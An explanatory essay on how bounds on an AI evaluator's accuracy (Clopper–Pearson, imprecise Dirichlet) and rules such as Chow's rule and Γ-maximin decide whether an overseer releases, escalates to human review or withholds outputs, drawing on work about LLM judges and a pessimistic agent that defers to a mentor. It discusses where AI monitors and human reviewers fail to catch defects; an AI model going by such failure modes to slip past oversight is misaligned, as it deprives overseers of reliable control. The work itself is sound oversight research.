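# How Bounds on an Evaluator's Accuracy Decide When to Accept, Escalate or Reject Its Verdicts

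## Accuracy bounds and the three responses to a verdict

Organisations that build or use AI systems often have far more machine output to check than people to check it, and many now have a second AI model do the first check. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe large language models in this role ("LLM judges") as a cheap and scalable substitute for human annotators, but note that they mark some wrong answers as right and some right answers as wrong. Anyone who relies on such a judge has to decide, for each output, whether its verdict is reliable enough to act on.

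An overseer is the person or organisation responsible for what happens to a system's outputs, such as code patches or replies to customers. An evaluator, usually an AI model, examines each output and returns a verdict of "pass" if it judges the output sound or "flag" if it does not. The overseer can then release the output for use, escalate it to a paid human reviewer, or withhold it from use. After a pass, releasing the output accepts the verdict and withholding it rejects the verdict. The choice depends mostly on q, the probability that the output is sound given the evaluator's verdict.

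No one can observe q, so overseers estimate it from labelled checks, in which someone compares the evaluator's verdict with a trusted answer, normally a careful human one. These checks take expert time, so the record tends to be short, and many values of q could have produced it. An overseer can ignore this uncertainty and act on the best single estimate, or can keep the whole range of values consistent with the record and ask which response that range supports. Imprecise probability, a branch of statistics and decision theory, provides tools for the second approach.

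### What a short record leaves open

Suppose an auditor draws 50 outputs at random from those the evaluator has passed, has experts check them, and finds 46 sound. (These figures, like the payoffs and error rates below, are illustrative.) The obvious estimate of q is 46/50, or 0.92. But if the true q were 0.85, about 11 in 100 such audits would still find 46 or more sound outputs, and if it were 0.97, about 6 in 100 would find 46 or fewer. Fifty checks therefore do not reliably distinguish a q of 0.85 from a q of 0.97, though an overseer might reasonably want to review every output in the first case and none in the second.

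Two of the methods statisticians use to turn such a record into bounds matter here. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for q is [0.808, 0.978]. It contains every value of q that a two-sided binomial test at the 5% level would not reject on this record, and if an auditor repeated the procedure many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true q. The imprecise Dirichlet model, with its one setting s at 2, gives [0.885, 0.923], the range of probabilities that the next passed output is sound as prior opinion varies within a limit. This range is narrower because it averages over sampling variation, which the Clopper–Pearson interval has to cover.

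The Clopper–Pearson limits come straight from the binomial distribution. The lower limit is the value of q at which an audit would turn up 46 or more sound outputs with probability exactly 2.5 per cent, and the upper limit is the value at which it would turn up 46 or fewer with that same probability. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the form that software uses, with quantiles of the beta distribution, a family of curves over the proportions from 0 to 1. For x sound outputs in n checks the limits are

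lower = the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

upper = the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

which here means Beta(46, 5) and Beta(47, 4). Textbooks call the interval "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution itself. The name misleads a little. As *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) points out, the coverage is at least 95 per cent whatever the true proportion, so the interval is conservative, and usually somewhat wider than it need be.

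The more familiar error bar, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would give [0.845, 0.995]. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which approximates the spread of an average by a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, advises against that approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. The approximation is worst for accuracies near 0 or 1, and a good evaluator's accuracy is near 1. For example, a score of 50 out of 50 would give an error bar of width zero.

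Intervals from real judges are of the same order as the one in the toy example, which was about 0.17 wide. Lee and colleagues took votes from Chatbot Arena, where users say which of two anonymous models gave the better reply, and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs. They then used the human votes on a tenth of the pairs to correct for the judge's errors. Their 95% intervals for the win rates of six models had average lengths between 0.18 and 0.27. A win rate is a different quantity from q, but these lengths give an idea of how much doubt is left when human labels are scarce.

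The imprecise Dirichlet model starts from a different worry. A Bayesian calculation needs a prior distribution for q, and with little data the choice of prior colours the answer. Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed the model in 1996 for cases where there is no prior information at all; his running example is a closed bag of marbles whose colours nobody knows. The method is to do the Bayesian calculation with every prior in a large family at once and to report the lowest and highest results. With a sound outputs in n checks, as Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, sets out, the bounds on the probability that the next output is sound are

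lower = a / (n + s)

upper = (a + s) / (n + s)

and with a = 46, n = 50 and s = 2 these come to 46/52 and 48/52. The setting s works like a handful of extra, unseen observations. The lower bound counts them all as failures and the upper bound counts them all as successes. Before any data arrive the bounds are 0 and 1, and the gap between them shrinks as s/(n + s). In the marble example, one red marble in six draws gives bounds of 1/8 and 3/8 for the next one at s = 2. Bernard recommends an s of 1 or 2: a value near zero lets a few observations settle too much, and a very large one lets no amount of data settle anything.

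The Clopper–Pearson and imprecise Dirichlet intervals are more closely related than their widths suggest. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* notes that the Clopper–Pearson limits coincide with Bayesian limits from two extreme priors, Beta(0, 1) for the lower and Beta(1, 0) for the upper. Bernard identifies these as the most extreme priors in the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1. After 46 sound outputs in 50, both methods therefore use the same two posterior distributions, Beta(46, 5) and Beta(47, 4). The imprecise Dirichlet interval for s = 1 runs between their means, 0.902 and 0.922. The 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the first, 0.808, to the 97.5th percentile of the second, 0.978.

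Which interval an overseer should use depends on what the bounds are for. A person judging a single output, who cares only about the average payoff, needs the probability that this output is sound, which the imprecise Dirichlet model bounds. An overseer about to apply one policy to many thousands of outputs has reason to look at the tails as well, because if the true q is 0.81, it applies to all of them and the losses add up. The imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives the narrower interval, also has a known weakness. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), a study of how to estimate the chance that several components of a plant fail together, concludes that the model with s = 2 learns too fast when a count is zero, as it would be if the audit found no defects. Fifty sound outputs out of fifty give [0.962, 1] under the imprecise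 Dirichlet model and [0.929, 1] under Clopper–Pearson. An overseer who fears rare defects that cause large losses will probably not want to exclude a q of 0.94 after fifty clean checks, as the first interval does.

### Sets of probabilities and bounds on payoffs

Either interval can serve as the overseer's accuracy interval [l, u], where l and u are the lowest and highest values of q consistent with the evidence. A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval occasionally excludes the true value of q, so anyone who treats its ends as firm limits accepts a small risk of error.

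An accuracy interval is a special case of a credal set, which is the set of all probability distributions compatible with the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a credal set to a committee, in which each probability function represents one member's opinions and the whole committee represents the state of belief. When the only question is whether an output is sound, a single number, q, determines the whole distribution, so the committee has one member for each value of q between l and u.

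The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that someone may refuse to give a single probability because they have clearly judged that the evidence does not warrant one, not because they are confused. Any number, including the midpoint of a range, would then be arbitrary. The case for keeping the range is strongest where the arbitrary choice of a number would decide what happens next. In an example from *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018), a coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.28 and 0.70, and a gambler may take one of six bets on it. One bet has the highest expected gain if the probability of heads is below 2/5, another if it is between 2/5 and 2/3, and a third if it is above 2/3. If the gambler picks a probability from the range arbitrarily,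 that choice also determines which bet to take.

When the probabilities are known, the standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reviews this principle and the alternatives people use when the probabilities are unknown. With a credal set, each option has a range of expected payoffs, one for each distribution in the set. The smallest is the option's lower expectation, and the largest is its upper expectation. Troffaes, following Walley, also interprets the lower expectation as a price. At any price below it, the option's expected payoff exceeds the price under every distribution in the set.

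In the overseer's problem, the expected payoff of each response is linear in q, so its smallest and largest values over [l, u] can be found by calculating it only at l and u.

### Payoffs, and the rule for a known q

To compare the responses, we assign a payoff to each outcome. A sound output that goes into use earns b = 1, which sets the unit, and an unsound one loses L = 9. Each human review subtracts k = 0.4. We assume for now that the reviewer is perfect, though real reviewers will not be, so sound outputs go into use after review and unsound ones do not. Withholding an output has a payoff of 0.

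| Response | Payoff if sound | Payoff if unsound | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | −9 | 10q − 9 |
| Escalate | 0.6 | −0.4 | q − 0.4 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing does at least as well as escalating when

qb − (1 − q)L ≥ qb − k

The gain from a sound output, qb, cancels from both sides, leaving (1 − q)L ≤ k, or q ≥ 1 − k/L. A review is worthwhile when the expected damage it prevents exceeds its cost. With the payoffs above, the threshold is 1 − 0.4/9, or about 0.956.

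Escalating does at least as well as withholding when qb − k ≥ 0, or q ≥ k/b, which is 0.4. The loss L does not affect this threshold because a perfect reviewer lets no defect through, so escalating only requires that sound outputs be frequent enough to justify the review. The rule for a known q is therefore to release at 0.956 or above, withhold at 0.4 or below, and escalate in between.

This is a form of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, whose 1970 work on pattern recognition dealt with machines that may decline to classify an item. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes. If a wrong label carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of c, the machine should give the positive label when the probability of that label exceeds 1 − c, give the negative label when that probability is below c, and decline in between.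 Setting b and L to 1 in the overseer's problem gives the same thresholds, with the review cost k in place of c. The overseer's version is lopsided because releasing a defect carries nine times the loss of holding back a sound output.

The thresholds depend on the payoffs, so we can't judge whether an interval is narrow enough until the payoffs have numerical values. If the loss L from an unsound release were 2 instead of 9, the upper threshold would fall to 0.8, and the whole Clopper–Pearson interval from the audit would lie above it. If L were 99, the threshold would rise to 0.996, far higher than fifty checks could establish. The middle region exists only while the review cost k is below bL/(b + L), which is 0.9 here. When k reaches 0.9, the two thresholds meet at q = 0.9 and review is no longer worthwhile at any q.

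The rule is useful to an overseer with bounds because it needs so little information about q. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* notes that when c = 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability exceeds 0.8, and whether it exceeds 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference. An interval that lies wholly inside one region therefore determines the response just as a single number would. The lower and upper expectations from the audit show that one of its two intervals lies wholly inside a region and the other does not.

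| Response | Clopper–Pearson, q in [0.808, 0.978] | Imprecise Dirichlet (s = 2), q in [0.885, 0.923] |
|---|---|---|
| Release | −0.92 to 0.78 | −0.15 to 0.23 |
| Escalate | 0.41 to 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

The imprecise Dirichlet interval lies entirely between 0.4 and 0.956, so every value of q in it favours escalation. A point estimate would lead to the same response here, whether it is the raw frequency of 0.92 or the estimate from a uniform prior, 47/52 or about 0.904. The Clopper–Pearson interval crosses the upper threshold. Releasing beats escalating by 0.2 at its top end, but escalating beats releasing by about 1.3 at its bottom end. Withholding is never the best response under either interval, since escalation yields at least 0.4 throughout.

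Chow assumed that the decision-maker fully knows the probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes this and cites Giorgio Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant error. An overseer who uses 0.92 in the rule as though it were q runs the same risk. With these payoffs, the estimate is only 0.036 from the threshold, about one standard error of a proportion measured on fifty cases.

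### From the evaluator's error rates to q

The audit above measured q directly, because the auditor sampled from outputs that had already received a pass. Often, a developer or outside tester instead runs the evaluator on outputs known to be sound and outputs known to be defective, and reports two rates. The detection rate is the share of defective outputs that the evaluator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags. These rates alone don't determine the probability that a particular passed output is sound, which also depends on the defect rate, the share of all outputs that are defective.

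Bayes' rule connects the three, most simply in terms of odds. The odds that an output is sound, given a verdict, equal the odds before the verdict times a factor for the verdict:

after a pass: (1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − detection rate)

after a flag: false-alarm rate / detection rate

Suppose an evaluator has a detection rate in [0.80, 0.95] and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, on a task with a defect rate in [0.01, 0.10]. The prior odds that there is no defect are between 9 to 1 and 99 to 1. A pass multiplies these odds by between 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 and 0.95/0.05 = 19. The lowest q after a pass is therefore 0.977, from odds of 9 × 4.75 = 42.75 to 1, and the highest is 0.9995, from odds of 99 × 19 = 1,881 to 1. A flag divides the prior odds by between 16 and 19, so the lowest q after a flag is 0.321, from odds of 9/19 to 1, and the highest is 0.861, from odds of 99/16 to 1. Checking only the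 ends of each range is enough because q moves in one direction as either rate rises.

One evaluator therefore needs two accuracy intervals, [0.977, 0.9995] after a pass and [0.321, 0.861] after a flag. The worst case, meaning the lowest q, occurs at a low detection rate after a pass, because more defects go undetected, and at a high detection rate after a flag, because more of the flags are deserved.

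The flag interval is the wide one, and nearly all its width comes from the defect rate. With the defect rate fixed at 0.10, q after a flag runs only from 0.321 to 0.360 as the detection rate varies. With it fixed at 0.01, q runs from 0.839 to 0.861. At that lower defect rate, an evaluator with a detection rate of 0.80 is right about 95 per cent of the time, but 86 per cent of the outputs it flags are sound. People who know only its overall accuracy will probably trust its flags too much.

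The value of q after a pass also depends on the defect rate. If the detection rate stays at 0.80, q falls below 0.956 once more than about 18 per cent of outputs are defective, and releasing is no longer the best response. At 30 per cent, q is about 0.917, close to the auditor's finding of 46 sound outputs in 50. The same evaluator, with the same error rates, could therefore have produced both the poor audit record and the much better pass interval. An overseer who applies an audit result from one task to another assumes that defects are equally common in both.

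Lee and colleagues give a practical reason to doubt that assumption. People often collect human-labelled data to study a judge's errors only once, in advance, while the outputs to be judged in use arrive later, in batches that may each have a different share of correct answers. In their simulation, the judge's error rates stayed fixed, half of the outputs in use were correct, and the correct share in the labelled data varied from a quarter to three quarters. Estimates that carried over the probability that an output is correct given the verdict were biased whenever the two shares differed, while estimates based on the judge's error rates were not. This is a reason to measure detection and false-alarm rates separately and combine them with the defect rate of the task at hand, although that defect rate must then be bounded too.

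The corners can overstate the uncertainty because they combine values that may not be able to occur together. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that ignoring which values of a medical test's two accuracy rates can occur together gives strictly wider bounds on the prevalence of a disease. In the paper's empirical example, the bounds can be substantially wider. An overseer can rule out some combinations by counting the share of outputs that the evaluator flags. Suppose that it flags 9 per cent over a long run and its false-alarm rate is 0.05. A detection rate of 0.95 then implies that 4.4 per cent of outputs are defective, and a detection rate of 0.80 implies 5.3 per cent. In both cases q after a flag is about 0.53, so the wide interval narrows almost to a single value. This requires knowing the false-alarm rate exactly. If that rate could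 be anything from 0.03 to 0.07, q after a flag again has a wide range, from 0.31 to 0.76. On a new task, the overseer has no run of verdicts to count and can use only the corners.

An evaluator's error rates may also change with the answers it marks, though the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judge models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. The judges were scored by Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when marking Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 when marking Gemma 3 12B's, and the 95% interval around the lower score included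 zero. Gemma 4 31B showed a similar gap, scoring 0.53 and 0.18 respectively. On mathematics questions, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These results cover two judges and a few hundred questions, and stronger judges may be steadier. Still, the evaluator in the worked example has a J between 0.75 and 0.90, while Fiedler's highest estimate for the two subjects was 0.67. Detection bounds of [0.80, 0.95] are a favourable assumption, and an overseer should want them measured on outputs from the system under review. Fiedler similarly concludes that people who compare models should check the judge separately on each model before using one set of error rates for all of them.

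If the bounds hold, the overseer can apply the thresholds to each verdict. The whole pass interval lies above 0.956, so the overseer can release passed outputs without knowing where in the interval q falls. Flagged outputs can't be released, because even the highest q in their interval, 0.861, is too low. But the flag interval contains 0.4, the threshold between withholding and escalating. Escalating a flagged output has an expected payoff between −0.08 and 0.46, against 0 for withholding it. Withholding is better only if more than about 7 to 9 per cent of outputs are defective, depending on the detection rate, and the overseer knows only that the defect rate is between 1 and 10 per cent. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020), which uses bounds on the accuracy of COVID-19 tests to work out what a test result implies, describes the same problem.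 An analysis that only bounds the unknowns will typically only narrow down the best action, and reaching a single decision may require a criterion for choosing under ambiguity. One such criterion is to decide by the worst value of q in the interval. Others still allow more than one response.

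## Γ-maximin: deciding by the worst plausible accuracy

Under Γ-maximin, the overseer picks the response whose lower expectation, the worst expected payoff consistent with the evidence, is highest. In the last example, escalating a flagged output has a lower expectation of −0.08 and withholding it has a lower expectation of 0, so the overseer withholds it.

### The reason for the rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule its usual foundation. The journal version appeared in 1989, and economists call the rule maxmin expected utility. The argument starts from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is either red or black. The first urn holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in the second is unknown. A person wins $100 by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn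 from one of them. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within each urn, but to prefer betting on the first urn.

No single probability fits these preferences. Someone who would rather bet on black from the first urn than on black from the second must think the chance of black in the second is below one half. By the same reasoning, they must think the chance of red is also below one half, but the two chances have to add up to one. Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that the person has too little information about the second urn to form one prior, so they consider a set of priors. Because they are averse to uncertainty, they value each bet by its smallest expected utility over that set. If every mixture of colours is possible, the smallest expected payoff is $0 for a bet on the second urn and $50 for a bet on the first.

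Gilboa and Schmeidler then prove that a person's preferences fit the rule, for some utility function and some closed and convex set of priors, exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. Three are standard: the person can rank all options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The other two replace the independence axiom of expected utility, which requires anyone who prefers f to g to prefer a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, whatever h is. One of them, certainty-independence, requires this only when h has the same value in every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the full axiom ignores hedging, since h might do well exactly where g does badly.

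Under the fifth axiom, uncertainty aversion, if a person is indifferent between two options, hedging with a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin to choose between betting on red and black in the second urn, the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so the bet is as good as one on the first urn.

The theorem derives the set of priors from a person's choices, whereas an overseer starts with an interval from an audit. Gilboa and Schmeidler also allow for the overseer's case, by reading the set as the possible distributions in a statistical problem. Their axioms then support the minimax criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 thought it reasonable when a prior distribution does not exist or is unknown. The axioms show that this caution is consistent, but not that it is required, because they assume uncertainty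 aversion. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, disputes that assumption. He argues that rational choice under ambiguity aims at robustness rather than at avoiding ambiguity, and calls ambiguity aversion only a "semi-rational" response.

### Why only the lower bound counts

Γ-maximin selects escalation for the audit's Clopper–Pearson interval, [0.808, 0.978]. The table shows the lower expectations for this interval, the two that came from the evaluator's error rates, and a much wider one.

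| Accuracy interval | Release | Escalate | Withhold | Γ-maximin response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a pass, [0.977, 0.9995] | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0 | Release |
| From the audit, [0.808, 0.978] | −0.92 | 0.41 | 0 | Escalate |
| After a flag, [0.321, 0.861] | −5.79 | −0.08 | 0 | Withhold |
| Very wide, [0.2, 0.98] | −7 | −0.2 | 0 | Withhold |

Every figure in the table comes from the bottom end of its interval, and this follows from the payoffs. Take a response that pays s if the output is sound and t if it is unsound. Its expected payoff is

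t + q(s − t)

If s is at least as large as t, the expected payoff never falls as q rises, so its smallest value over [l, u] is at l. All three responses meet this condition, so comparing their lower expectations is the same as comparing their expected payoffs at q = l. In this problem, Γ-maximin is therefore the rule for a known q with l in place of q: release if l is at least 0.956, withhold if l is at most 0.4, and escalate in between. The upper bound has no effect, so audit intervals of [0.808, 0.81] and [0.808, 0.978] would both lead to escalation.

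This makes the rule easy to apply but hides differences in how well the evidence supports each choice. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper that builds on Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, distinguishes two standards. Choosing one option over another is objectively rational if the chosen option's expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its minimum expected utility is at least as high. On the audit interval, escalating beats withholding by both standards, but it beats releasing only by the subjective standard, because releasing has higher expected utility at the top of the interval.

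The decision in the last row of the table is harder to defend. With q anywhere in [0.2, 0.98], the overseer knows almost nothing about the evaluator, yet the rule withholds the output without asking a human. In the worst case, only one output in five is sound, so a review that costs 0.4 recovers 0.2 on average, for a net loss of 0.2. At the top of the interval, a review would gain 0.58, but the rule gives that gain no weight. Γ-maximin also withholds everything passed by a new evaluator with no record, because the imprecise Dirichlet model starts from bounds of 0 and 1.

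Withholding an output also produces no label, whereas reviewing it does, and enough labels would narrow the interval on the evaluator's accuracy. An overseer who applies the rule to one output at a time, counting only the payoff from that output, could withhold indefinitely and never learn that the evaluator was accurate.

### Acting on the opposite of a verdict

The upper bound matters when one of the overseer's options is worth more if the evaluator is wrong than if it is right. Suppose the evaluator compares two answers to a customer's question and names the better one. The overseer can send the answer it names, or reverse the verdict and send the other. Sending the better answer is worth 1 and sending the worse one is worth 0. If q is now the probability that the evaluator has named the better answer, following the verdict is worth q on average and reversing it is worth 1 − q. Having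 a human choose between the answers is worth 0.45 after accounting for their time. The evidence puts q between 0.3 and 0.9.

The lower expectation is 0.3 for following, at the bottom of the interval, and 0.1 for reversing, at the top. The human's 0.45 is higher than both, so Γ-maximin picks the human. Yet at every value of q, either following or reversing has an expectation of at least 0.5, so the human is not the best option at any accuracy the evaluator could have. If u were 0.54 instead of 0.9, reversing would have a lower expectation of 0.46 and the rule would pick it, so here the response does depend on the upper bound.

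Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, use an example with the same structure. The options are two opposite bets on an event with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and a sure payment of 0.4. Γ-maximin selects the sure payment. In the coin problem from Troffaes, it likewise selects, from six bets, the one that pays 2.35 on either side of the coin, although at every probability in the range at least one other bet has a higher expected gain.

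The gap arises because each option has its own worst case. Following does worst if the evaluator is poor, and reversing does worst if it is good, so the two worst cases can't both hold. Troffaes describes Γ-maximin as the best play in a game against nature, where nature picks the distribution that minimises the expected gain. In the follow-or-reverse problem, nature in effect picks a different q for each option before the overseer compares them.

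### When a coin toss is acceptable

There is a reply in the spirit of Gilboa and Schmeidler's fifth axiom, which is to toss a fair coin and follow the verdict on heads and reverse it on tails. The expected payoff is

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

whatever q is. That beats the human's 0.45, so if the toss is among the options, Γ-maximin picks it. A biased coin would do worse, because its payoff would depend on q again and the worst case would fall below 0.5. The toss gets its guarantee by ignoring the evaluator, since the customer receives one of two answers at random.

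This kind of hedging can't help when choosing among releasing, escalating and withholding. The expected utility of any mixture of these responses also never falls as q rises, so the mixture's lower expectation is the weighted average of theirs, which never exceeds the best of them. Random spot checks of passed outputs can still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as the labels they produce.

Where a coin toss would help, its guarantee depends on who can predict the result. Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, treat worst-case choice as a game against a bookie who selects a distribution from a set, and show that the right decision depends on whether the bookie selects it before or after seeing the information the agent acts on. Likewise, if whoever produces the answers could predict the toss, they could make q 0.3 whenever the overseer was going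 to follow the verdict and 0.9 whenever the overseer was going to reverse it. The guarantee would then fall to 0.2, the average of 0.3 and 0.1, which is far worse than the human. The toss therefore has to happen after the answers and the verdict are fixed, using a source that nobody upstream can predict.

Whether a coin toss is acceptable also depends on the stakes. The guaranteed 0.5 is an average, and half of the customers still get the worse answer. That may be tolerable over thousands of minor replies, but it is hard to justify to someone whose important case was decided wrongly by a toss. The toss also beats human review here only because review is expensive. If the human always chose correctly, a net payoff of 0.45 would mean that a review cost 0.55, more than half the value of a right answer. In most cases that call for careful oversight, the loss from an error is much larger than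 the cost of a reviewer's time, so review would have a net payoff above 0.5 and there would be no reason to toss.

### Seidenfeld's objection

Suppose the overseer chooses the coin toss because it guarantees an expectation of 0.5, and the coin lands heads. The overseer has learned nothing about q, but must now choose between following the verdict, with a lower expectation of 0.3, and asking the human, with 0.45. Under Γ-maximin, the overseer asks the human. The same happens after tails, because reversing the verdict has a lower expectation of only 0.1. An overseer who reapplies the rule after the toss therefore always ends up with 0.45, even though the original plan guaranteed 0.5 and the overseer could have foreseen abandoning it.

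The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has made this kind of objection for many years. Seidenfeld (2004), in *A contrast between two decision rules for use with (convex) sets of probabilities*, compares Γ-maximin with E-admissibility, which keeps every option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Troffaes reports that Γ-maximin does worse in this comparison when the problem is sequential, with one decision following another. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, adapt an example of Seidenfeld's that combines a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 with another known to be one half. Γ-maximin rejects an action at each of two later decision points, but judged from the start, the plan made up of the rejected actions has a higher minimum expected utility than the plan that results from following the rule. Kikuti and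 colleagues call this incoherent choice, and note that it can't happen to someone who maximises expected utility with a single utility function and a single non-zero probability measure.

Schervish and colleagues connect the trouble to the failure of the independence axiom, which Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened to make room for hedging. A hedge is worth more than either of its parts, but once the coin has landed, the overseer is left with only one part. The defect is therefore closely tied to the rule's main attraction. This defect can also lead people to turn down free information, a problem large enough to treat separately.

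One response is to stick to the plan. Kikuti and colleagues distinguish a resolute decision maker, who commits to a whole strategy at the outset, from a consequentialist one, who at each point considers only the choices that remain. They side with the consequentialist, partly because a decision maker with limited resources can't compare every possible strategy in advance. An organisation can more easily be resolute about something as simple as a coin toss than a person can, because software can make the toss and send the answer before anyone reconsiders. This response is less convincing for long sequences of decisions that nobody could have listed beforehand, and there Seidenfeld's objection seems to me to stand.

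The rule also has some merits. Schervish and colleagues prove that bets it individually prefers to not betting never combine into a sure loss. They prove the same for E-admissibility, so this result doesn't favour either rule. But Γ-maximin gives each option a score that doesn't depend on the alternatives, so adding a fourth response can't reverse the order of the first three. An overseer who has to write down a policy and defend it will probably value that. Nehring would not count it as a merit, since he argues that robust choice should depend on the context.

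Grünwald and Halpern add that the worst-case criterion is less pessimistic than people often think, because its solution often coincides with the best choice under some "maximum entropy" prior, roughly the least committal distribution in the set. In the overseer's problem, this defence holds only for some intervals. If entropy has its ordinary meaning, the least committal q is the one nearest to 0.5. For the audit interval that is 0.808, the same value that Γ-maximin uses. For the interval [0.2, 0.98] it is 0.5, where escalating yields 0.1 and withholding yields 0, so the two approaches disagree in the case where Γ-maximin looked too cautious.

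### Irreversible errors and the pessimistic agent

The case for the rule is strongest where errors are irreversible. An overseer who escalates too often wastes reviewers' time, but the reviews reveal the mistake, and the overseer can change the policy. If the overseer wrongly releases a patch that destroys the only copy of a database, changing the policy won't restore the data. A loss of L = 9 means that nine sound outputs offset the harm from one defect. If almost no number of sound outputs would offset it, L is very large, and the release threshold is too high for a short record to show that it has been met. Releasing on an optimistic guess could then do permanent harm.

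*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) formalizes this idea for a reinforcement-learning agent, which acts, receives rewards and adjusts. The agent starts with prior probabilities over a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from any history of actions. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward among them. This is Γ-maximin with the selected models as the credal set. A higher β admits less probable models, which makes the agent more pessimistic.

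Limiting the worst case to plausible models is important. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which maximising the worst possible return did more harm than good. Even pessimism limited to plausible models discourages an agent from trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give their agent a mentor, which may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs, and calculates the return the mentor would get if both were correct. The mentor chooses the action if that return exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero.

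They prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy is in the long run at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability that the agent defers to the mentor approaches zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In a toy example, heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor picks between them by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

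The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E within a limit on computational complexity, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world-model μ, and c is a constant that depends on E. The mentor may still cause E, but a mentor who can be trusted not to do so makes it unlikely that E ever happens. The designers don't need to be able to describe E, or even to recognise it when it occurs.

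The proof relies on a twin of the true model that is identical to it until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. Before E happens, both models predict every observation equally well, so no evidence can lower the twin's probability relative to the true model's. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another action or, if none has a worst-case value above zero, defers to the mentor.

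The constant c is the prior probability of the twin divided by that of the true model, so the denominator in the bound is the twin's prior probability. If that probability is one in a million, keeping the chance of failure below 1 per cent requires a level of pessimism, β, of at least 0.99999999. At β = 0.95, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the twin's prior probability is above 5 per cent. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over, which helps but leaves c unchanged.

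All of this depends on strong assumptions. The agent must give positive prior probability to both the true world-model and the mentor's actual policy. Its set of models must contain the twin, and the rewards it observes must stay above some positive minimum. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to get there. Cohen and Hutter say the calculation is intractable unless the set of models is very simple, and they offer the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

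An overseer can still borrow the agent's way of judging its mentor. The agent judges its own actions by the worst case, but it judges the mentor by a random draw from its beliefs. Γ-maximin applied the worst case to the human as well, which is why it withheld outputs without review when q was in [0.2, 0.98]. An overseer with a probability distribution over that interval could instead draw a value of q and escalate whenever the expected payoff of a review, q − 0.4, exceeded a random positive margin. Some of the uncertain outputs would then reach a reviewer, and the labels would narrow the interval. This requires a distribution over q, which bounds alone don't supply.

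The human reviewer in the overseer's problem has a harder job than the mentor in Cohen and Hutter's. The mentor takes over and acts, so they only have to avoid causing a disaster themselves, while the reviewer has to spot the defect in a machine's output. Cohen and Hutter warn that in designs where a mentor watches and intervenes, the mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never have taken it themselves.

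## E-admissibility and interval dominance: rules that can leave several responses open

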